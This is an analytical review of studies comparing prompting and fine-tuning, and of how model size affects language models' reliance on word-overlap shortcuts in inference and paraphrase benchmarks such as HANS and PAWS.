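Mosbach and colleagues ran the best-known controlled comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. They used seven OPT models, which are base models from Meta with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. For each size, they drew ten samples of 16 labelled examples and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 40 epochs. The fine-tuned models also answered by predicting "Yes" or "No" as the next word, so both methods produced labels in the same way.

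The inference examples came from MNLI (without its neutral pairs) or RTE, and the test was the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table gives the average HANS accuracy of the fine-tuned models minus that of the prompted models of the same size, in percentage points. The columns differ in how the researchers chose which checkpoint to test (a checkpoint is a saved state of the model during training).

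| Parameters | RTE examples, checkpoint with best RTE score | RTE examples, checkpoint with best HANS score | MNLI examples, checkpoint with best MNLI score | MNLI examples, checkpoint with best HANS score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

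Prompting never clearly beat fine-tuning at the same model size. The two smallest models, not shown, stayed near 50% with either method. Fine-tuning led by a wide margin at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters because prompting barely worked at those sizes. Prompted models scored about 50% on HANS up to 6.7 billion parameters and only three or four points more at 13 billion.

In the same results, comparing models of unequal size can mislead. The fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model scored two or three points higher than the prompted 30-billion one, even with checkpoints chosen by their RTE or MNLI score. The prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned models of up to 2.7 billion parameters by 5 to 11 points, so a comparison with those smaller models alone could make prompting look better than fine-tuning.

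None of these models scored high on HANS. The prompted 30-billion OPT averaged 56.7% with MNLI examples and 60.5% with RTE examples, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. GPT-3 averaged 92% on the same part of HANS, also with 16 MNLI examples in its prompt. That is about 35 points above the prompted OPT with MNLI examples, whereas the two methods differed by at most 15 points at any one size of OPT. GPT-3 is about six times larger than the largest OPT in the test, but it was also trained differently, so the 35-point gap can't be attributed to size alone.

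The paraphrase half of the experiment doesn't explain GPT-3's lead on PAWS, because a model that hasn't learned the ordinary task, QQP, can't show whether a method generalises. With QQP examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0% on QQP, where always answering "not duplicate" scores 63.2%, and 49.8% on PAWS-QQP, where the constant answer scores 71.8%. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the constant answer on QQP. Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT was too small for the task. The answer words may also have contributed, since the paper pairs "Yes" with "not duplicate" and "No" with "duplicate", the reverse of the natural reading, though this may be an error in the text.

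### Choosing checkpoints by their HANS score

An OPT model's accuracy on HANS can swing widely during fine-tuning, even while its accuracy on pairs like those in its training data is stable. Mosbach and colleagues' main results use the checkpoint with the highest HANS score from each run. This makes fine-tuning look better than it is, because the highest of several fluctuating scores is partly due to luck and finding it requires the test set's labels. Prompting doesn't benefit in this way because it produces no series of checkpoints to choose from.

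The effect is clearest in the 30-billion-parameter model with MNLI examples. The fine-tuning figures are approximate because they combine the prompted model's averages with rounded differences.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS, lexical overlap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 71 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning, checkpoint with best MNLI score | 65 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning, checkpoint with best HANS score | 61 | 67 |

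Choosing by HANS score raised the HANS score by ten points and lowered the MNLI score by about four, so the HANS score went from about eight points below the MNLI score to six points above it. Mosbach and colleagues report that the larger models fine-tuned on MNLI often scored at least as high on HANS as on MNLI, but for the 30-billion-parameter model, the average result depends on choosing by HANS score.

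They defend this by arguing that someone could make the same choice with very little data. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. But those 50 labelled examples are about three times as many as the 16 used for training, and someone could just as well use them to choose a prompt. With the best of the ten prompts containing MNLI examples, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% on HANS, above the fine-tuned average of 67%.

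Fine-tuning still matched or beat prompting without this advantage. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another open family of base models, and chose checkpoints by their RTE score. Fine-tuning and prompting scored the same at 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning scored two to eight points higher at the other four sizes, up to 12 billion. Fine-tuning can also use more data. The larger OPT models improved on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128, but even 32 RTE examples did not fit in OPT's prompt.

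Two further choices by Mosbach and colleagues limit how far their results apply to current models. They tested only the lexical overlap part of HANS, which is the easiest part for the stronger models, and left out the other two because preliminary experiments showed similar trends. They also excluded instruction-tuned models because the extra training would make it hard to tell what caused any difference. Their comparison is therefore fair to both methods, but it uses models that respond poorly to prompts.

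### Does learning from fewer examples make a model more robust?

Liu and colleagues tested the argument for prompting more directly. If shortcuts come from exposure to a dataset, a model that needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy should do better on unfamiliar data. They compared models with equal accuracy on the familiar test set to see which scored higher on other data. For inference, they trained models on either MNLI or SNLI and tested them on the other, on a medical dataset and on HANS.

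Across five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, each increase in size reduced the number of examples needed. But when models had equal accuracy on the familiar set, their average accuracy on unfamiliar inference data barely changed with size. More pre-training text both reduced the number of examples needed and improved this accuracy on unfamiliar data. The average may hide an effect on HANS, where Tu and colleagues found that BERT-large scored nine points higher than BERT-base.

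Zero-shot results suggest that avoiding training on a dataset's labelled examples isn't enough to make a model generalise better. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on varying numbers of examples, with the task phrased as a prompt, and plotted its accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on the familiar set. Zero-shot models, including a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, fell on or below this line. GPT-3 had no labelled examples from the dataset, yet it generalised no better than expected for a small fine-tuned model with the same accuracy on the familiar set. They used an early version, text-davinci-001, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for later models.

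### Recent models, prompted and fine-tuned

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found that fine-tuning hurt performance on unfamiliar test sets. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with a few examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned both on 10,000 SNLI examples and tested them again. The table also includes their best encoder, DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI (about 550,000 examples). The eleven unfamiliar test sets did not include HANS.

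| Model and method | SNLI | Six harder sets | Five easier sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

The advantage on the harder sets has two parts. Prompted Gemini scored 28 points higher than fine-tuned DeBERTa-large. Fine-tuned Gemini still scored about 17 points higher, so about 17 of the 28 points come from using a different model and the other 11 from prompting it. For GPT-4o-mini, the total is 16 points, with 11 from the model and 5 from prompting. In both cases, the model accounts for more than 60% of the difference.

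This split is approximate. The part credited to the model combines the effects of size, more pre-training, newer methods and training on 10,000 examples instead of 550,000. Stacey and colleagues name size as only one of the likely reasons. The part credited to prompting may be slightly too large for GPT-4o-mini, because a set counted as "harder" if the GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on it, and that baseline appears to be the fine-tuned model. Averaging over all eleven sets avoids this problem, and on that average fine-tuning lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by about four points and Gemini's by about five.

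The contrast with OPT probably has two causes. First, the 30-billion-parameter OPT could hardly do the task from a prompt, so fine-tuning could improve it a lot, whereas GPT-4o-mini already scored 85% on SNLI. Second, a model learns much more about a single source's peculiarities from 10,000 examples than from 16. No one has yet varied these two factors separately on these tests.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two recent open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MNLI examples. They did not use HANS to choose among models. With neutral and contradiction merged into one label, both models scored 92% to 93% on MNLI. On HANS, LLaMA got 99.9% of the entailed items right but only 39.2% of the non-entailed items, and Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. The gaps between the two labels are 61 and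 54 points, compared with 22 for prompted GPT-3.

Both models have more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, so size doesn't prevent a fine-tuned model from using the shortcut. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs contains only about six with complete word overlap, which suggests that the models either extended a weaker pattern from ordinary pairs or already tended to use the shortcut before fine-tuning. Prompting the same two models on HANS would help show which explanation is right, but Gao and colleagues did not do this.

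### Why controlled comparisons still disagree

Ghosh and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning and found flaws in studies favouring either method. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave the two methods different models or different numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting ran fine-tuning for only one epoch, or for two to five. Short training particularly disadvantages fine-tuning on HANS, where Tu and colleagues and Min and colleagues both found that longer fine-tuning helps BERT.

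Ghosh and colleagues avoided these problems by using artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of digits or letters that cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They gave 18 base models of up to 13 billion parameters the same strings, either in the prompt or as training data. A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings of the same kind with one error.

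Fine-tuning was better than prompting on the language the models had learned. The two methods were about equal on five related languages with progressively more altered rules, and both did well only on the closest one. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, models of every size were nearly perfect, while prompted models varied widely between families and often, though not always, improved with size. Size may therefore matter more for prompting than for fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found.

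The kind of generalisation matters too. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning and tested what they could infer from it. One test checked whether a model given a fact in one direction could use it in reverse. Models generally generalised more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning, with some exceptions. Inferring new facts from given ones is a different problem from ignoring a shortcut, so this result is only indirect evidence about HANS or PAWS.

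### Does success on one test predict success on another?

Much of the evidence above comes from one test set at a time. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether results from one test set hold on others. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, a newer open family, on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. They tested each model on seven other datasets, including HANS and PAWS, treating the sentence pairs in PAWS as premise and hypothesis.

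Results for the largest models of the two families depend heavily on the choice of test. The results are averages over three runs with 128 MNLI examples, using the checkpoint with the best MNLI score.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | SciTail (science exam questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 30 billion | 89.0 | 59.3 | 48.6 | 74.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 87.4 | 61.5 | 66.9 | 53.7 |

The two models score within about two points of each other on MNLI and HANS, but OLMo2 leads by 18 points on PAWS and OPT leads by 21 on SciTail. Someone who tested only on HANS would conclude that they generalise equally well. OPT's score also drops 30 points from MNLI to HANS, which shows how weakly it can generalise when HANS scores are not used to choose the checkpoint.

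Boglioni and colleagues then compared checkpoints within each training run. A model that gets better at MNLI tends to get better at everything, so they first predicted each test score from the MNLI or SNLI score at the same checkpoint. They then checked whether checkpoints that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. This was true for some models and pairs of tests, but for others, checkpoints that scored better than predicted on one test tended to score worse than predicted on the other. The relationship did not become more consistent in larger models.

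Mosbach and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned OPT model can match a prompted one on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but they didn't show which method would do better on PAWS. No comparison described here involves both prompting and fine-tuning a single model that is good enough at paraphrase for its PAWS score to be meaningful, so we don't know how much of GPT-3's large lead on PAWS came from prompting.

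## Within one model family, do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

Comparing sizes within one family avoids many of the problems of comparing GPT-3 with RoBERTa, because developers usually train all the sizes on similar text with similar methods. The two most detailed studies of Meta's Llama models seem to disagree. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger chat models were more likely to use shortcuts. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that larger base models scored higher on HANS.

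The results are compatible because the two teams tested different kinds of Llama model and put different examples in the prompts. Much of the decline in the chat models also comes from a growing tendency to answer "entailment", not from a reduced ability to tell the pairs apart.

When performance declines as models get larger, researchers call it inverse scaling. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this can happen when a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one, so a larger model gives the wrong answer more consistently. It can also happen when the solved examples in a prompt are correct but misleading. In one such task, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, and it relies on the outcome instead of the odds.

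### How Shortcut Suite works

Yuan and colleagues' test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six shortcuts. Its standard set is a balanced sample of 3,000 pairs from the MNLI development set. Another three sets come from HANS, with 3,000 items each for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, half of them entailed. The remaining sets alter the standard pairs in ways meant to leave the correct label unchanged:

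- *Negation* adds a true statement with a negative word to the end of the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". Negative words are a sign of contradiction in MNLI.
- *Position* repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- *Style* rewrites the premise in the language of the Bible, using an automatic style-transfer model.

Yuan and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat (Meta's 2023 chat models) at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. They later added LLaMA-3-Instruct, from 2024, at 8 and 70 billion. They gave every model except LLaMA-3 a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with three random MNLI examples. They also tried both prompts with chain-of-thought instructions, which a later section covers.

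Yuan and colleagues' published sample prompt offers three labels even for a HANS pair. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which reuses the suite, counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, and they presumably did the same. A model that picks one of three labels at random then gets 33% of the entailed items right and 67% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is still 50%, but its label gap is minus 33 points. A small model can therefore score well on non-entailed items by guessing.

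### LLaMA-2-Chat: a stronger habit of answering "entailment"

Yuan and colleagues say that LLaMA-2-Chat shows inverse scaling with both the zero-shot and the few-shot prompt. The table gives the non-entailment accuracy they report, and the balanced accuracy and label gap calculated from their figures. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in points.

| HANS part | Size | Few-shot: non-entailed | Balanced | Label gap | Zero-shot: non-entailed | Balanced | Label gap |
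| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 7B | 75.3 | 70.9 | −8.8 | 40.0 | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| | 13B | 48.5 | 73.0 | 49.0 | 42.2 | 70.6 | 56.8 |
| | 70B | 3.6 | 51.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 26.2 |
| Subsequence | 7B | 59.5 | 56.4 | −6.2 | 46.4 | 59.6 | 26.4 |
| | 13B | 12.4 | 49.9 | 74.9 | 6.0 | 52.9 | 93.7 |
| | 70B | 3.1 | 51.5 | 96.7 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 7.8 |
| Constituent | 7B | 33.1 | 44.5 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 43.0 | 35.2 |
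| | 13B | 12.1 | 52.3 | 80.3 | 0.8 | 48.4 | 95.1 |
| | 70B | 1.6 | 50.6 | 98.0 | 34.9 | 56.4 | 42.9 |

With three MNLI examples in the prompt, non-entailment accuracy falls with each increase in model size on all three parts. Averaged over the parts, it falls from 56% to 24% to 3%, while the label gap grows from 3 points to 68 to 97. Balanced accuracy changes much less, from 57% to 58% to 51%. The 7B and 13B models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but the 13B model answered "entailment" much more often.

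The 70B model may still have been able to distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs well, despite its low balanced accuracy. On lexical overlap, it answered "entailment" to 98.2% of the items. On a set with equal numbers of each label, the highest balanced accuracy possible at that rate is 51.8%. The model scored 51.8%, so every pair it rejected was non-entailed. Its threshold for answering "entailment" may simply have been too low. Its final answers alone are not enough to measure how well it could distinguish the pairs.

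The habit of answering "entailment" still counts as a shortcut because it depends on word overlap. The 70B model scored 57.8% on the standard MNLI pairs with the same kind of prompt. Only a third of those pairs are entailed, so it must have given another answer to at least 24% of them. On each part of HANS, it gave another answer to less than 2% of the pairs.

ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model in the test, answered "entailment" to every HANS item after the same three-example prompt. But it scored only 35.6% on the standard pairs, close to guessing, so it may have been giving one answer to almost everything. Even small models can give a constant answer, and doing so on HANS is evidence of a shortcut only if the model behaves differently on standard pairs.

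The 7B model's small label gap is also weak evidence that it relies less on shortcuts, because it could barely do the task. It scored 40.2% on the standard pairs, where guessing gets 33.3%. The few-shot figures therefore compare a small model that can hardly do inference with larger models that do it partly by using shortcuts. They support Yuan and colleagues' warning about the larger models, but they are not a reason to prefer the 7B model.

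The zero-shot results don't support the inverse-scaling claim. Non-entailment accuracy on the constituent part was 25.4% at 7B, 0.8% at 13B and 34.9% at 70B. On average across the three parts, the 70B model had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the 7B model (56% against 54%) and a slightly smaller label gap (26 points against 33).

The 13B model is the outlier, with an average gap of 82 points. Yuan and colleagues found that the 13B model leaned towards "entailment" and the 7B model towards "neutral" on the standard pairs as well. Some of the zero-shot differences on HANS therefore come from answer preferences that appear even without complete word overlap.

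### LLaMA-3 and GPT-4

LLaMA-3-Instruct allows a cleaner comparison because its smaller model can do the task. In the zero-shot test, the 8B model scored 62.2% on the standard pairs and the 70B model 74.5%. Yuan and colleagues say that inverse scaling continues on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS:

| HANS part | Size | Entailed | Non-entailed | Balanced accuracy | Label gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
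| Lexical overlap | 8B | 84.3 | 89.2 | 86.8 | −4.9 |
| | 70B | 94.3 | 96.8 | 95.6 | −2.5 |
| Subsequence | 8B | 88.3 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 40.0 |
| | 70B | 99.7 | 39.9 | 69.8 | 59.8 |
| Constituent | 8B | 79.0 | 40.1 | 59.6 | 38.9 |
| | 70B | 83.9 | 11.1 | 47.5 | 72.8 |

Size had a different effect on each part. On lexical overlap, the larger model was better on both labels, so it was better at tracking who did what to whom. On the subsequence part, it scored 11 points higher than the smaller model on entailed items and 8 points lower on non-entailed ones. It told the two apart about as well as the smaller model did, but answered "entailment" more often.

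The constituent part is a real case of inverse scaling. Balanced accuracy fell by 12 points to slightly below chance, so a stronger tendency to answer "entailment" does not fully explain the decline. The 70B model accepted 89% of the false conclusions and only 84% of the true ones. With this prompt, the model did not use words such as "if", "said" and "remembered" to separate true conclusions from false ones. Because the part has only ten templates, a few sentence types that the model always got wrong could account for most of the decline.

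The averages over the three parts don't show the differences between them. Average balanced accuracy was 72% for the 8B model and 71% for the 70B, while the average label gap rose from 25 points to 43. GPT-3's results differed between the parts in the same way in Si and colleagues' experiment. In LLaMA-3, the difference between the parts is larger for the 70B model than for the 8B.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on every part of HANS, with an average zero-shot balanced accuracy of 90% against 63%. Yet its average label gap was larger, at 12 points against 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the smaller gap because it made many mistakes on both labels, so a small gap is weak evidence against shortcut use unless balanced accuracy is also high. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models and changed more than size between them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

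The few-shot HANS scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are also less precise than the size of the suite suggests. All 12 match a whole number of correct answers out of 150, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had used all 1,500 items per label. GPT-4's 71.3% on the non-entailed subsequence items therefore probably has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

### Llama base models improve once the prompt has examples

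Madaan and colleagues tested the 2024 Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They used all 30,000 HANS items and four other inference datasets, including MNLI and ANLI. The prompt listed the choices as A for entailment and B for non-entailment, and the researchers counted the letter the model gave the higher probability as its answer.

Without examples in the prompt, the 8B, 70B and 405B models all did poorly on HANS. One example helped a great deal, those after the third or fourth added little, and scores levelled off at around ten examples. Scores rose with model size on HANS and most of the other datasets. All three models had trained on the same amount of text, so the gains come from size rather than extra training data.

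Madaan and colleagues report HANS accuracy without splitting it by label, but this matters less than it does for PAWS. The two HANS labels are equally common, so the improvement with size has to come from telling the pairs apart better. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the gains extend to the copied clauses that LLaMA-3-Instruct got wrong or come mostly from the lexical-overlap pairs.

Other base models show similar results. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 52% on HANS without examples and 73% with several, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near chance. Mosbach and colleagues found that prompted OPT models also began to rise above chance only at the largest sizes.

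To see when the ability develops, Madaan and colleagues trained an 8B and a 70B model from scratch on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The 70B model pulled ahead early on most datasets. The 8B model never got above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. Since the finished Llama 3.1 8B scores above chance, they conclude that models of this size learn the task late in training. A small model can apparently make up part of the difference by training on more text.

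Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily accuracy rose during training, on a scale where 1 means that it never fell and 0 means no trend. The steadiness score for HANS accuracy was 0.32 for the 8B model and 0.57 for the 70B, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for MNLI. A model's HANS accuracy can therefore fall from one checkpoint to the next, and a small difference between two released models may be no more meaningful than these fluctuations.

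The researchers also checked whether the training text could have included the test items. They looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both, then compared scores with and without the matching items. They found almost no matches for HANS and no inflated scores on any of the datasets.

This check has three weaknesses for HANS. It used the two models trained from scratch, whose training text differs from that of the released Llama 3.1. The 8B model scored at chance on HANS, so there was no gain that contamination could explain. A search for exact matches would also miss sentences made from the HANS templates with other nouns and verbs, and training on such sentences was enough to raise BERT to 100% in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

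On ordinary pairs, size also affected the kind of mistakes the models made. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI pairs that the 405B model had got wrong and found every one at least somewhat ambiguous. They then scored the models on MNLI pairs that 100 people had labelled, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Replacing the original labels with the majority choice of the 100 raised accuracy from 49% to 51% for the 8B model, from 58% to 68% for the 70B and from 64% to 70% for the 405B. Answers that the original labels marked wrong were therefore more often the majority choice for the two larger models than for the 8B.

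### Why the two sets of results differ

Larger base models did better, but larger LLaMA-2-Chat models did worse when prompted with examples. A likely reason is that the two studies took their examples from different sources. Madaan and colleagues drew them from each dataset's own training or development items, so the prompts for HANS contained solved HANS pairs. Yuan and colleagues used MNLI pairs, almost none of which have complete word overlap. A model can learn from HANS examples that overlap doesn't guarantee entailment, but it would rarely learn this from three MNLI examples. If "out of distribution" means that the test items differ from the examples in the prompt, only Yuan and colleagues tested out of distribution.

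The experiments also differ in the kind of model and how it answers. Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which chose between two letters, and left instruction-tuned models to future work. Every Llama model in Shortcut Suite was an instruction-tuned chat model that wrote one of three labels. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The safest reading is that larger Llama models make better use of HANS examples when given them, and that this advantage did not extend to chat models given MNLI examples or only an instruction.

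Larger models seem to give more stable answers. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) gave models 15 differently worded instructions for ANLI, an inference dataset written to fool models. A companion paper, *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023), lists the models as LLaMA and its instruction-tuned version Alpaca, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The larger models changed their answers less from one instruction to another. Stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, though, because a model that always follows the same shortcut also gives the same answer under every instruction.

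### Shortcuts other than word overlap

On the altered MNLI pairs in Shortcut Suite, larger LLaMA-3 models are more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy also drops more. When the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant negation, the 70B model's accuracy fell 15 points, from 74.5% to 59.7%, and the 8B model's fell 11 points, from 62.2% to 51.6%. Raw losses are a poor way to compare sizes because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points.

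Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use a fairer measure, the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

*Share kept* = (accuracy on altered items − chance) ÷ (accuracy on original items − chance)

For LLaMA-3-Instruct, with chance at 33.3%, this gives:

| Alteration | 8B: share kept | 70B: share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 63% | 64% |
| Position | 69% | 74% |
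| Style | 75% | 74% |

By this measure, the 70B model was slightly less sensitive to the position of irrelevant phrases, but size made no difference to sensitivity to the other two alterations. Even GPT-4, which did very well on HANS, fell from 85.6% to 54.3% with the added negation, losing more than half of its above-chance performance. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on these items, as expected if it used negative words as a shortcut, although the strangeness of the added phrases may also have contributed to its errors.

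Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied their measure to a different kind of test, in which they deleted every noun from inference pairs and checked how much performance remained. A person can't label many of the pairs without their nouns. The cleanest size comparison is between the 7B and 32B base models of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data. On MNLI, the 7B model kept 68% of its above-chance performance without nouns and the 32B model kept 70%. On ANLI, whose makers tried to remove shortcuts, they kept only 14% and 19%.

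The 32B OLMo model was clearly better at hard inference than the 7B model, scoring 62% on intact ANLI pairs against 51%, but it was no less able to label MNLI pairs from leftover cues. The same pattern appeared on new pairs that no model could have trained on. Without nouns, the 7B and 32B models kept 73% and 75% on new pairs written in MNLI's style, compared with 54% and 57% on new pairs written to avoid the best-known cues.

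These results show that the cues are enough to get many MNLI labels right, but not that the models depend on them when given the whole sentence. On the intact new pairs without the known cues, the 7B model scored 95% and the 32B model 98%, so both could evidently do the inference without them.

The study also offers a way to separate a model's bias towards one label from its ability to tell the labels apart. Damaged text pushed several models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the items from its score on each item, then picked the label with the highest result. This raised the share of performance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept on MNLI from 22% to 49%. The same correction would show how well LLaMA-2-Chat 70B could tell the labels apart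 on HANS, but it requires the model's label scores, not just its answers.

Other recent size comparisons, on tasks further from HANS, also give mixed results:

- *Caliper* (2026) measured how far models rely on familiar wording in questions about cause and effect. Models from the 2025–2026 generation, including Llama 4 and Qwen3-Max, depended on it about as much as those from 2024, and going from 14 to 671 billion parameters did not remove the effect.
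- In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family raised the basic score from 0.30 to 0.56. On a task that required recognising atypical cases, it rose only from 0.31 to 0.35.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each of several benchmarks. Small models averaged 66% on those problems and large ones 42%, though selecting problems because large models did worse on them exaggerates the difference.

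Even in the newest families, average scores can be higher while reliance on surface cues stays the same. None of these three comparisons used HANS or PAWS, so they can't show whether the particular pattern in LLaMA-3 has persisted.

### PAWS: near chance in one test, no penalty in another

Yuan and colleagues also ran a zero-shot paraphrase test, with QQP as the ordinary set and PAWS as the challenge set. The results for the LLaMA-2 and GPT models, in per cent, were:

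| Model | QQP | PAWS | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 61.6 | 49.5 | 12.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 73.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 71.7 | 52.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.2 | 74.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 64.2 | 9.5 |

A tenfold increase in size raised LLaMA-2-Chat's PAWS score by only 2.5 points. The 13B and 70B models handled ordinary question pairs reasonably well, so their PAWS scores near 50% suggest a weakness with word order rather than a failure to understand the instruction. Yuan and colleagues found that models answered "duplicate" more often on PAWS than on QQP, as we would expect if they used word overlap as a shortcut.

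How to interpret a score of 50% depends on the version of PAWS, and Yuan and colleagues do not say which one they used. Five of their eight models scored between 49.5% and 52.0%. The simplest explanation is that half the pairs in their sample were paraphrases and that these models called nearly every pair a paraphrase. In that case, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 74.3% is well above the 50% that a model would score by always giving the same answer, unlike GPT-3's similar score on PAWS-QQP, which is not well above the score for a constant answer on that test.

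GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo on both sets, although it is the stronger model. It may have used a stricter or looser standard for treating two questions as the same than the one used for Quora's labels. A breakdown by label would show which, but the published scores don't include one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's report on its 2024 models, reports a very different result. It plots PAWS scores against QQP scores for the 8B, 70B and 405B models, before and after instruction tuning, and finds no sign that the way PAWS was built lowered any model's score. The same models still did much worse on the challenge sets for question answering and mathematics than on the ordinary ones, so they were not robust in general.

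The plot compares a model's scores on the two tests, and equal scores can both be low. A model that always answered "not paraphrase" would get about 63% on QQP and 72% on PAWS-QQP, so it would do better on the second test without detecting a single paraphrase. Because Meta's finding covers all three sizes, it gives no reason to think size removed the problem. A change in the training data or methods between Llama 2 and Llama 3 would explain it better.

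Several differences could account for the conflict with Shortcut Suite. The models come from different generations, and the two teams may have used different prompts or different parts of PAWS. The newer models may also have seen more of PAWS during training. Meta's contamination table does not include PAWS. Meta removed exact matches with benchmark prompts from its post-training data, but this would not remove other PAWS pairs built in the same way.

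### Paraphrases that Llama 3 still misses

The best evidence on the role of the prompt comes from Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), who introduced *PARAPHRASUS*, a benchmark that combines ten sets of sentence pairs. They tested a version of Llama 3 Instruct 8B compressed to run with less memory. They asked the model the same question in three ways: whether two sentences were "paraphrases", were "semantically equivalent" or were "expressing the same content".

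The researchers also used each version to label the English training pairs of PAWS-Wiki, 44% of which are paraphrases. When the prompt used the word "paraphrases", Llama 3 answered yes for 79% of the pairs. Even if those pairs included every true paraphrase, they must also have included at least 62% of the non-paraphrases, so the model's accuracy was at most 65%. It answered yes for 59% of the pairs with "semantically equivalent" and 56% with "expressing the same content".

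The newer-generation 8B model therefore still had the overlap problem, but changing one phrase in the prompt greatly reduced it. This makes the prompt a strong candidate for explaining the conflicting PAWS results. It is still unclear how the PAWS version and earlier exposure to the data affected those results, because nobody has tested LLaMA-2 and Llama 3 on the same pairs with the same prompts and checked both for exposure.

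Answering "not paraphrase" more often improves PAWS scores but also leads models to reject more true paraphrases. Michail and colleagues measured this with 167 sentence pairs that are certain to be paraphrases, taken from guidelines for annotating sentence meaning. The table shows error rates in per cent, so lower is better. PAWS-X contains 2,000 PAWS-Wiki test pairs in English and in six translations. Always answering "not paraphrase" gives a 44% error rate on PAWS-X.

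| Model and question | PAWS-X | Certain paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases" | 44.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3, "expressing the same content" | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases", four PAWS examples | 39.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent", four PAWS examples | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3, "expressing the same content", four PAWS examples | 33.2 | 50.9 |
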